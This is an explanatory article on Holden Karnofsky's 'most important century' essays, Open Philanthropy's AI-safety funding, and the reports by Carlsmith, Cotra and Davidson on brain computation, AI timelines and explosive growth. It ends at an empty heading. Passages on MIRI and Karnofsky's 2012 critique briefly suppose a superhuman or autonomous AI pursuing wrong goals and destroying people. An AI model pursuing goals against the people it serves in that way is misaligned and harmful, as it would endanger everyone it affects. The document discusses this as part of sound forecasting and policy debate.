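# The "Most Important Century" essays and their influence on donors to AI safety

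## What is the "most important century" series, and why was it written?

The "most important century" series is a set of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropy executive, argued that advanced AI could make the 21st century the most important in human history. He published them on his blog, Cold Takes, between July and September 2021. At the time he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker that had by then recommended more than $1 billion in grants. Much of the argument came from long technical reports by his staff. Open Philanthropy was also a leading funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and other donors have since entered the field. There is little direct evidence that the essays brought donors in, or that they did so more than the reports,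 which are much harder to read, and some of it suggests otherwise.

Karnofsky called his blog Cold Takes because he usually wrote his posts at least a month before publishing them, as he explains in Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)*. The blog also covers sport, the difficulty of describing an appealing utopia, and whether life has improved since prehistory. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* offers the AI essays as linked posts, an audio version for podcast apps, a single printable PDF, and e-books. The e-book files are free, or $0.99 in the Kindle store, the lowest price he could set there. On 5 October 2021 Ezra Klein interviewed him at length for The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021), and told listeners that he had "a lot of trouble believing" some of the wilder predictions but thought them worth entertaining.

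Karnofsky argues that technology could eventually produce a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy, which might be wonderful or terrible to live in. He thinks this could happen within decades, rather than the thousands of years many people would expect, if someone builds what he calls PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that can do the work of research and invention. For most of history, more resources led to more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas brought more resources, so growth sped up. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago because people who grew richer stopped having more children. AI systems that produce ideas would restore it, since more money could be used to create more of them. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he put the chance of such systems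 this century at better than even. If he is right, people alive now have a chance to shape everything that follows, and he thinks they are not ready for it.

Karnofsky says almost none of these ideas are original to him. He credits years of conversation with Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and above all the reports.

### Who decides where the money goes

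A donor owns the money and decides how much to give away and, at least broadly, what for. Very rich donors rarely pick every project themselves. They set up a foundation to hold the money and rely on a grantmaker, whose staff look for, investigate and choose projects. An adviser only recommends grants, and the donor can refuse them. The grantee is the charity, university or researcher who receives the grant and does the work.

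Open Philanthropy combined two of these roles, grantmaker and adviser. People call it a grantmaker, and its staff chose nearly all the grants, but most of the money belonged to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy recommended grants for Good Ventures to pay, so it was formally an adviser with one very large client, which had helped to found it.

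This makes the claim that "the essays moved donors" ambiguous. It could mean that they persuaded Tuna and Moskovitz, the staff who advised them, some other wealthy person, or thousands of people giving small amounts. It could also be confused with a claim about people who changed career and became grantees, who are not donors. Open Philanthropy is an especially difficult case because Karnofsky, who wrote the essays, was already in charge of the advice. In 2021 the organisation split its leadership. Alexander Berger became co-chief executive for global health and wellbeing, and Karnofsky kept the "longtermist" side, which judges a grant by how much it improves the whole future of humanity. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, that he wanted the split partly because he had become surer that this could be the most important century.

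### From bed nets to AI

He began his career with a very different standard of evidence. While working at a hedge fund in his twenties, he looked for a website that would tell him where a donation would help the most people, but found only sites that compared charities' overheads. So in 2007 he and a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public. They wanted programmes with strong evidence behind them, a low cost per person helped, and the ability to use more money. The Against Malaria Foundation was the first charity to meet all three criteria. It hands out insecticide-treated bed nets at about $5 each, randomised trials support their use, and GiveWell estimated the cost of saving a life at $3,000 to $5,000.

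A mutual friend introduced Karnofsky to Tuna and Moskovitz. He told 80,000 Hours that he considered the meeting a low priority and flew to San Francisco mainly to go on a date. Other philanthropic advisers began by asking donors what they cared about. GiveWell instead offered to help other people as well as it could, whatever the donors cared about, and the couple liked this approach. They said they wanted to do the most good possible and offered an initial donation. The collaboration started as GiveWell Labs, an attempt to give away $1 million as well as possible without GiveWell's usual rules. It was renamed Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became a separate organisation in 2017, so published accounts give both years for its founding.

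Working for one wealthy family instead of the public let Karnofsky consider riskier grants. He studied the history of large-scale philanthropy, and its successes impressed him. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick had funded the development of the contraceptive pill. He drew from them the idea of "hits-based giving", in which a donor accepts many failures for the sake of an occasional enormous success. It is hard to see how a grantmaker could justify spending on AI without some such rule, since randomised trials can't test whether a grant helps prevent a global catastrophe.

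Karnofsky had already considered the argument about AI and decided not to recommend donations to the organization making it. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had formed around Yudkowsky, who believed that a machine much smarter than people would probably destroy them unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. Karnofsky explained his decision in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", which he posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2012. He thought an AI built to pursue a goal on its own would be dangerous even if its designers had carefully tried to prove the goal safe, because their theory might be wrong. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design he called "tool AI", in which software works out an answer and shows it to a person but leaves the person to act on it, the way a map program proposes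 a route. And he saw little in the institute's record to suggest that its staff were the right people to solve such a hard problem.

In 2014 Karnofsky was still arguing with MIRI. In a conversation whose transcript he published, he said he could see how to do good in Africa, but "I don't know how to look into the far future situation". Years later the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast read those lines back to him and asked what had changed. Karnofsky replied that more than half of the answer was boring: he had kept working on the question and had learned what research might reduce the risk. Most of the rest was progress in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on large amounts of data, which made it easier to imagine that existing approaches to AI might lead to transformative AI. He also conceded that his main objection in 2014 had been that the whole story sounded crazy,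 not that any particular part of it was wrong. Hindsight has shaped this recollection, but it fits the series he later wrote, much of which answers that objection.

Soon afterwards, in 2015, Open Philanthropy put about $1.2 million into an AI safety research competition that the Future of Life Institute was running with money from Elon Musk. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced on Open Philanthropy's blog that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

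Open Philanthropy committed itself to AI about three years before it had a team writing reports on the subject, and five years before the series, so neither the reports nor the essays could have caused that first commitment. It came from reading, conversation and the judgement of a few people.

### Why he wrote it

Karnofsky gave his fullest explanation of why he wrote the series in an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), published on 19 August while he was still releasing the posts. He told Rob Wiblin that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a belief that few other people held. The reasoning behind it consisted of informal conversations, "whiteboard-y stuff, Google Docs floating around", so sceptics had nothing to read and criticise. Karnofsky called this unhealthy.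 The reasoning was also too long to explain in conversation.

The remedy was a project called worldview investigations, in which staff wrote up the most important parts of the belief, at whatever technical length it took, so that outsiders could criticise them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined at the beginning of 2019, when Open Philanthropy was starting the team, and later led it, describes the project in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). One model was GiveWell's public write-ups on bed nets. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it, and then either agree or show them where they had gone wrong. Their shorthand for the beliefs they had to check was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

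Carlsmith adds that they knew most of Open Philanthropy's potential audience would never read at that depth. They were betting that the reports were worth having for the few who would, and for others to spot-check. It is therefore a little unfair to judge the reports against the essays by how many donors each persuaded, since the reports were not written for that purpose.

By the summer of 2021, Karnofsky could point Wiblin to five of the reports: an estimate of how much computation it takes to match a human brain, two forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, and two studies of whether economic growth could explode. (None of the five was about catastrophe, the "AI bad" part, although Carlsmith was working on that too.) Karnofsky called the reports phenomenal, but thought they were dense and hard for "an interested layperson" to understand. A newcomer also couldn't easily see how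 a study of brains and a study of economic history belonged to the same argument. Karnofsky had put the picture together in his own head, but he had nowhere to send people for it, which he said more than once was driving him crazy. He meant the series to be somewhere he could send them.

Karnofsky did not present the series as a plan to move money. He told Wiblin that he would not call it the most strategic thing in the world, and that he had written much of it in his own time. When Wiblin suggested that Open Philanthropy needed more people who shared its outlook in order to find more good things to fund, Karnofsky agreed that this was part of it. He said the work was held back by how few people saw the world as he and his colleagues did. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that money was not the biggest bottleneck for longtermist causes. Open Philanthropy was giving them tens of millions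 of dollars and had far more available, but he did not think it could double its yearly giving even if it found every good person already in the field. It needed new people who shared its outlook and could become grantees.

On the series page, Karnofsky says he wants the thesis to get more attention, or else to give people more chances to criticise him and change his mind. The bold title served the second aim. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he chose it so people would know he was saying something crazy and should have to defend it.

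Donors do not appear as an audience in any of these statements of purpose. On the page, Karnofsky also thanks thirteen people by name for reading drafts, including his sister, his wife, Hassenfeld and Berger, but not Tuna or Moskovitz. This is limited evidence. Karnofsky was describing his own motives to a friendly interviewer whose employer counted Open Philanthropy among its biggest funders, and a man who advises billionaires has little reason to announce that he is writing for them. They could also just talk to him. Still, his public remark that money was plentiful is fairly credible, because it would be an odd way to appeal for more.

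Good Ventures, the donors' foundation, has an entry for the interview on its website, titled *80,000 Hours*. The entry quotes a line from the podcast's introduction saying that Karnofsky hoped to set out the worldview behind the longtermist grants and "encourage more people to join his efforts". So Good Ventures knew of the argument and was willing to circulate it. This doesn't show that the argument changed anyone's mind there, since by then the foundation had been funding AI work for six years.

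### What he has done since

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the AI company whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. His blog is out of date and still lists the Carnegie post. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*, reported that he was a "member of technical staff" working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) gives him the same title that August. He was still at the company in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* He apparently still worked there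 when Anthropic was about to list on the stock market, since Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* mentions, without naming him, that Daniela Amodei's husband is an employee.

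## How did the reports estimate when transformative AI would arrive?

Karnofsky's argument depends on transformative AI arriving this century, and three of the five reports he described to Wiblin are about when it might arrive. Ajeya Cotra used her colleague Carlsmith's estimate of the computation in a human brain to help estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system, and when someone could afford that much. Tom Davidson instead asked what the length of the search for AI so far implies about when it will succeed, without considering brains. All three wrote in their own names, and according to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, the organisation has no institutional view on AI and its staff often disagree.

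### How much computation matches a brain?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He measured speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, but warned that they were not a representative sample and that the way he found them may have favoured people who think the brain needs less computation.

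A shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compared the problem to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but not how few a cleverer design could use.

Carlsmith tried four ways of counting and gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) synapses, the connections between neurons. He thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.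 Learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signalling would add something, but he guessed that they would not change the range much, partly because many of these processes are slower.

The functional method takes the computation needed for a task that computers can already do and scales it up to the whole brain. An image-recognition network of the time needed about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith assumed that matching their full skill would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He described these assumptions as "very made-up", and when he varied them the estimate ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Some models of the retina implied figures as high as 10²⁰,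 but he trusted those even less.

His other two methods served mostly as checks. The limit method starts from the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. This isn't a strict ceiling for the brain, which need not work by anything like ordinary FLOP. The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Carlsmith found two estimates of this kind, one of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less and the other of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, and said he had not checked either.

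Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These numbers differ by a factor of a million, so the central estimate is quite uncertain. It is also surprisingly low. In 2020, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so on Carlsmith's best guess ten of them were already as fast as a brain.

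He noted that this did not mean human-level AI was close, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. He gave the example of a well-known image network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Cotra estimated how much computation training would take.

### How much computation would training take?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system using the methods of 2020. Nobody had built one, so she estimated the computation used by six "biological anchors", which are natural processes that had produced human intelligence.

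The lifetime anchor is based on the idea that a computer might learn what a person learns growing up, using the same amount of computation as the person's brain. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Cotra assumed that a person takes about 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*.

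If this estimate were right, somebody should already have built transformative AI. Training AlphaStar, the AI company DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP, and many companies could have paid for ten times as much computation. Cotra thought it very unlikely that they had all overlooked the chance to build the most valuable invention in history at that price.

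Cotra had other reasons to think that machines need more than a lifetime's computation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned from about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar from about 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play, and neither was close to transformative. Babies may also be born with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough idea of what a face looks like. A brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had found that human-made devices tend to cost between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural equivalents. Cotra therefore raised the median from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She then ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷, which moved the median to about 10²⁸. She still gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of her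 total weight.

Most of her forecast came from three neural-network anchors, which take the size of the brain from biology and the cost of training from machine learning. A neural network has a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training adjusts them using examples. Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allowed ten times more, because engineers' designs may be less efficient than the brain's. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, which suggested a network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses. Larger networks need more examples, and researchers had measured how quickly the need grows. Her formula, slightly simplified, was:

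training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the system does in one second of thinking at human speed, here about 10¹⁶ FLOP. N is the number of examples it needs, which rises with the number of parameters. H is what Cotra called the effective horizon length. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. Developers can immediately check whether a system predicted the next word of a text correctly, but they might have to wait years to find out whether it ran a company well.

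Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges, because longer horizons require proportionally more compute. The short range is centred on about 32 seconds, the medium range on about nine hours, and the long range on about a year. For a horizon of about 32 seconds, her median estimate was 10³¹ FLOP, which the formula gives if N is about 3 × 10¹³ examples, or one for every ten parameters.

The effective horizon, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A task that seems to need a long horizon may not need one. A match in the video game Dota usually lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its very fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra also tried a simple model in which some share of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that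 share from 80% to 20% lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes roughly 150,000 times as much computation. She had no good way to choose between the two, and wrote that differing intuitions about this seemed to explain much of the disagreement among people she had talked to.

The genome anchor also uses a brain-sized amount of computation and long horizons, but far fewer parameters. The human genome specifies a brain with only about 750 million bytes of information, so a network might need only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Cotra doubted this. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and she calculated that if the idea were right, about $2 million should be enough to train a mouse-sized network that could pick up new video games the way people do. Researchers had tried to build such systems without success.

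For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds) ago. She assumed that the typical ancestor was no smarter than a nematode worm, whose brain performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

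| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP needed in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
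| Neural network, long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Each median comes from a wide probability distribution. Cotra combined these distributions into one by giving each anchor a weight. She gave the three neural-network anchors 65% in total, including 30% for the medium-horizon anchor, the largest single weight. The genome and evolution anchors together received 20%. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. She chose these weights by judgement.

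### When could somebody afford it?

The table describes what training would have required in 2020. To estimate a date, Cotra forecast how many more FLOP a dollar would buy as hardware got cheaper, how far improved algorithms would reduce the FLOP needed for the same result, and how much more companies or governments would be willing to spend on a single training run. She assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's annual output.

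The following example uses her assumptions about spending and illustrative round numbers for the rest. AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300,000 trillion in 2020, several thousand times annual world output. Suppose that hardware prices halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed just as often. After ten halvings of each, the cost in 2045 would be about a million times lower, or $300 billion. If the American economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its output in 2045 would be about $440 billion, so the system would be affordable by then without any single breakthrough.

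Cotra repeated this calculation for every year up to 2100. For each year, she estimated the largest training run that somebody could pay for, then added up the probability she had assigned to requirements no larger than that. The total is the probability that training a transformative system is affordable by that year, and the increase from one year to the next is the probability that it first becomes affordable in the later year.

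*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten (Alexander, 2022), gives Cotra's headline results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra revised her views in 2022. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she spent most of her time on the 2020 requirements and relatively little on the final step, projecting prices, algorithms and spending. Those trends matter a great deal. If the cost in the example above fell half as quickly, the same system would still cost about $300 trillion in 2045.

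### Forecasting from past effort alone

Cotra's method requires many assumptions about how AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what a forecaster should believe before making any of them. He forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, and for no more money. Cotra's target was somewhat different, since AI could transform the world without being able to do all of these tasks.

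Researchers founded the field of AI at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and had AGI in mind more or less from the start. Davidson treated each year since then as a failed trial at developing AGI. Each failure is a little evidence that the problem is hard, so the estimated chance of success in the next year should fall slowly.

An 18th-century formula, Laplace's rule of succession, does this kind of updating. Under the rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). But before any trials the chance is 1/2, so someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year, which is unreasonably high. Davidson therefore used a more general version in which the forecaster chooses the starting chance. In its simplest form, if the chance in the first year is 1/m, the chance after n failures is 1/(m + n).

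If the chance of success in the first year of research was 1 in 300, then after 64 years without success, by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. Each further year without success adds one to the second number, so the chance for 2036 is 1 in 379 if all the earlier years fail. The chance that all sixteen years fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379, or about 96%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%. Starting from 1 in 100 gives about 9%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. The 64 failures affect the result much less than the starting chance, which Davidson chose partly by looking at how often researchers had achieved other ambitious goals in science and engineering.

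Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s. Epoch AI explains an alternative that counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on the problem as one trial. A doubling of that total counts as about 70 trials, however long it takes. Davidson did the same with the computation used to develop AI. When the field is growing quickly, these measures count more trials in the coming years, which raises the probability. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other choices he considered reasonable gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

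Davidson mentions Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least 10% for the same year. An estimate of 8% from almost no information makes that forecast look much less strange, though it doesn't prove Karnofsky right. A sceptic who says 0.1% now needs a specific reason to think AI is harder than other things people have tried to build.

Davidson's method is much less helpful for the rest of the century. His shorter *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. Cotra's figure for transformative AI by the same date was almost 80%. The gap comes partly from the different definitions and partly from Davidson's deliberate choice to leave out most of the evidence. His simplest version counts every year without AGI as a failure, even a year in which AI systems learned to write fluent prose. His report therefore supports taking AI seriously,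 but the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century relies much more on Cotra's report.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012, thought Cotra's approach was hopeless. He made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and several forecasters. It begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared computers with brains and projected that strong AI would arrive around 2010. A character called OpenPhil later defends Cotra's report.

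Yudkowsky thought it much easier to foresee that a technology will arrive than when. People predicted nuclear weapons, but not for 1945. He also denied that you can work out how much computation an engineer needs from the amount used by a brain or by evolution. He argued that evolution and researchers find solutions in very different ways, and that the computation researchers need depends on what they understand, which nobody can forecast. If anything, he expected new ideas to bring AI sooner than 2050. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky had made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

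Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He called Cotra's method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his own thinking about timing, meaning the biggest one that did not depend on trusting other people's judgement. He thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism attacked assumptions she had not made, in particular that researchers would actually build transformative AI by training an enormous network with the methods of 2020. Karnofsky read the report as setting a bound on the date. If brute force would be enough and would become affordable by some date, transformative AI will probably exist by then, because any better method would only bring it forward. He added that nothing in the report should change the mind of someone who expected AI sooner for other reasons.

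Moravec's failure is weaker evidence against Cotra's method than Yudkowsky's title, "The Trick That Never Works", suggests. Moravec considered only the computation needed to run a brain, as Yudkowsky himself says, whereas Cotra's report is about training. Alexander points out another problem with arguing from the record, which is that earlier forecasters expected AI too soon, while Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the opposite error and expected it too late.

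On the date itself, though, Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger than Cotra's. When he does consider training, he suggests that the right comparison lies somewhere between a human childhood and all of evolution. Cotra's anchors cover the same range, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the cost falls tenfold about every four years, so crossing that range takes about seventy years. These biological comparisons are therefore consistent with almost any date this century. The 2052 median comes from how Cotra weighted the anchors, and a reasonable person could have weighted them differently. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

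Karnofsky's defence works better for the claim he most needed, that transformative AI is likely this century. Someone who thinks it is centuries away has to explain why it would still be out of reach when companies can afford to train networks as large as a brain on enormous amounts of experience. They could answer that nobody knows how to build it, and Yudkowsky uses a version of this answer when he denies that the report gives even a soft upper limit. Cotra thought the computation in her evolution anchor would very likely be enough with 2020's methods. But her total for evolution counts only the animals' brains, and an evolutionary search also needs a world for the animals to live in. Simulating that world might take far more computation than simulating a worm's brain, which takes 10⁴ FLOP per second. This makes the evolution anchor, the highest of the anchors, a less secure upper limit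 than it looks, although it does not affect the neural-network anchors, which are given most of the weight.

The report's main result was a probability for every year, and Karnofsky said that he used it to think about *likely* timelines, so it is harder to accept that the report offered only a bound. Yudkowsky worried that a long and careful report, full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty, would give the final number more authority than it deserved. Cotra seems to have had a related worry. She released the report as a work in progress, in four Google documents, and asked readers not to share it widely in "a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter. A year later, Karnofsky summarised it for the general public.

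## What did the reports say about growth, takeoff and catastrophe?

In her report, Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20% to 30% a year, compared with about 3% a year since 1900. If economists had good reason to expect 3% growth until 2100, they could reject her forecast without considering her arguments about brains. Karnofsky prompted Davidson to look for such a reason, and Davidson (2021) reported in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that he had found none.

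He defined explosive growth as growth of at least 30% a year, which would double the economy every two to three years. His shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) illustrates this speed with the spread of mobile phones. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. If growth had been ten times faster, that change would have taken four years.

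### Extrapolating from history

According to the estimates Davidson used, annual economic growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. If growth kept accelerating in this pattern, it would reach 30% within decades.

Davidson built on the work of his colleague David Roodman. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a mathematical model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite, and the median date for this is 2047 in Roodman (2026), a re-release of his technical paper. Output cannot really become infinite. In the original paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth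 rate* (Roodman, 2020), he notes that the infinity disappears if the model also tracks natural resources, and that an explosion can then turn into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests.

Roodman's model fits recent history badly, implying that the economy should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Davidson therefore built a simpler model that starts from actual growth. In the past, each time world output doubled, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average. If growth starts at 3% and rises by 40% with every doubling, the first doubling takes about 23 years, the second 17 and the third 12. Growth passes 30% after seven doublings, or about 75 years. Davidson's model instead drew each increase at random from the historical record, with more weight on recent ones. Its median date for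 explosive growth was 2093, compared with 2043 in Roodman's model, and in 15% of cases explosive growth never occurred.

Neither model is much use without an explanation of why growth sped up. The ancient data are too poor to rule out roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE until about 1500. If growth was constant over that period, a single change around the industrial revolution could account for most of the increase in growth, and there would be much less reason to extrapolate.

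### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped

Davidson's preferred explanation is the loop between ideas and people that also appears in Karnofsky's series. In his example, every 100 new ideas, such as better farming methods, let the population double. A small population might need 3,000 years to think of the first 100. The doubled population needs only 1,000 years for the next 100, and after it doubles again, the next 100 take 300 years.

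A simple equation shows what the loop requires. Let K stand for everything that a richer society gets more of, and suppose that output is K^a, where a measures how strongly output responds to K. If society reinvests a share s of its output in K, then

growth rate of K = s × K^(a − 1)

If a is 1, the growth rate is constant. If a is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time K quadruples, because each addition to K has less effect than the last. If a is 1.5, the growth rate doubles each time K quadruples.

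Before about 1880, a richer society got more machines, more people and more ideas. Doubling the machines and workers would double output, since you could build a copy of every factory and staff it. The copies would need no new ideas, because any number of factories can use the same solar panel design at once. Doubling the ideas as well therefore more than doubles output, so a is greater than 1 and growth accelerates.

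Davidson dates the break in the loop to around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children. The population kept growing, but no longer because output was growing. Extra output still paid for more machines, but machines and ideas alone could not keep *a* above 1. This would explain why growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating and has stayed near 2% a year per person since.

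It is less obvious why growth did not then slow down. Davidson uses a standard equation for research, in which A is the level of technology, X is the amount of research effort, and φ (phi) describes how much harder or easier ideas become to find as technology improves:

growth rate of A = X × A^(φ − 1)

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from 80 years of American data. With that value, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year, so a society that doubles its technology needs almost nine times as much research to keep improving it at the same rate. Rich countries kept growing because their number of researchers grew exponentially. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so growth in the number of researchers should slow too. For this reason Davidson also took stagnation seriously. His central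 estimate was a 40% chance that by 2100 the world economy will take about fifty years to double.

Some independent evidence supports the theory. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years, the largest being Eurasia and the smallest Flinders Island, off Tasmania. The regions' ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory implies. But five regions is a very small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may simply have started with more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

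### How AI workers could restore the loop

If AI systems could do any job a person can do, for less money, they would design better chips and software and create wealth to pay for more computers. The richer society could then build and run more AI workers, and the cycle would repeat.

The same result follows from models that economists designed to explain growth since 1900. In those models machines have diminishing returns because people have to operate them. Davidson points out that after the first ten billion laptops, another billion would hardly help, since there would be nobody left to use them. If AI can use the laptops, this limit disappears, and output becomes simply technology multiplied by the stock of machines, A × K. The economy then grows at the rate

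s × A − d

where d is the share of machines that wear out each year. As an illustration, suppose that a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, society reinvests a fifth of output, and 5% of machines wear out. The economy grows by 5%. If technology then becomes four times better, so that the same machines produce $2 a year, it grows by 35%. Ideas that are harder to find would delay this acceleration, but growth goes on speeding up for as long as technology keeps improving.

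The argument depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, including scientific research, starting companies and running factories. A century of partial automation has not accelerated growth, and Davidson saw no particular reason to think that more automation at the same pace would.

### Davidson's probability and the bottlenecks

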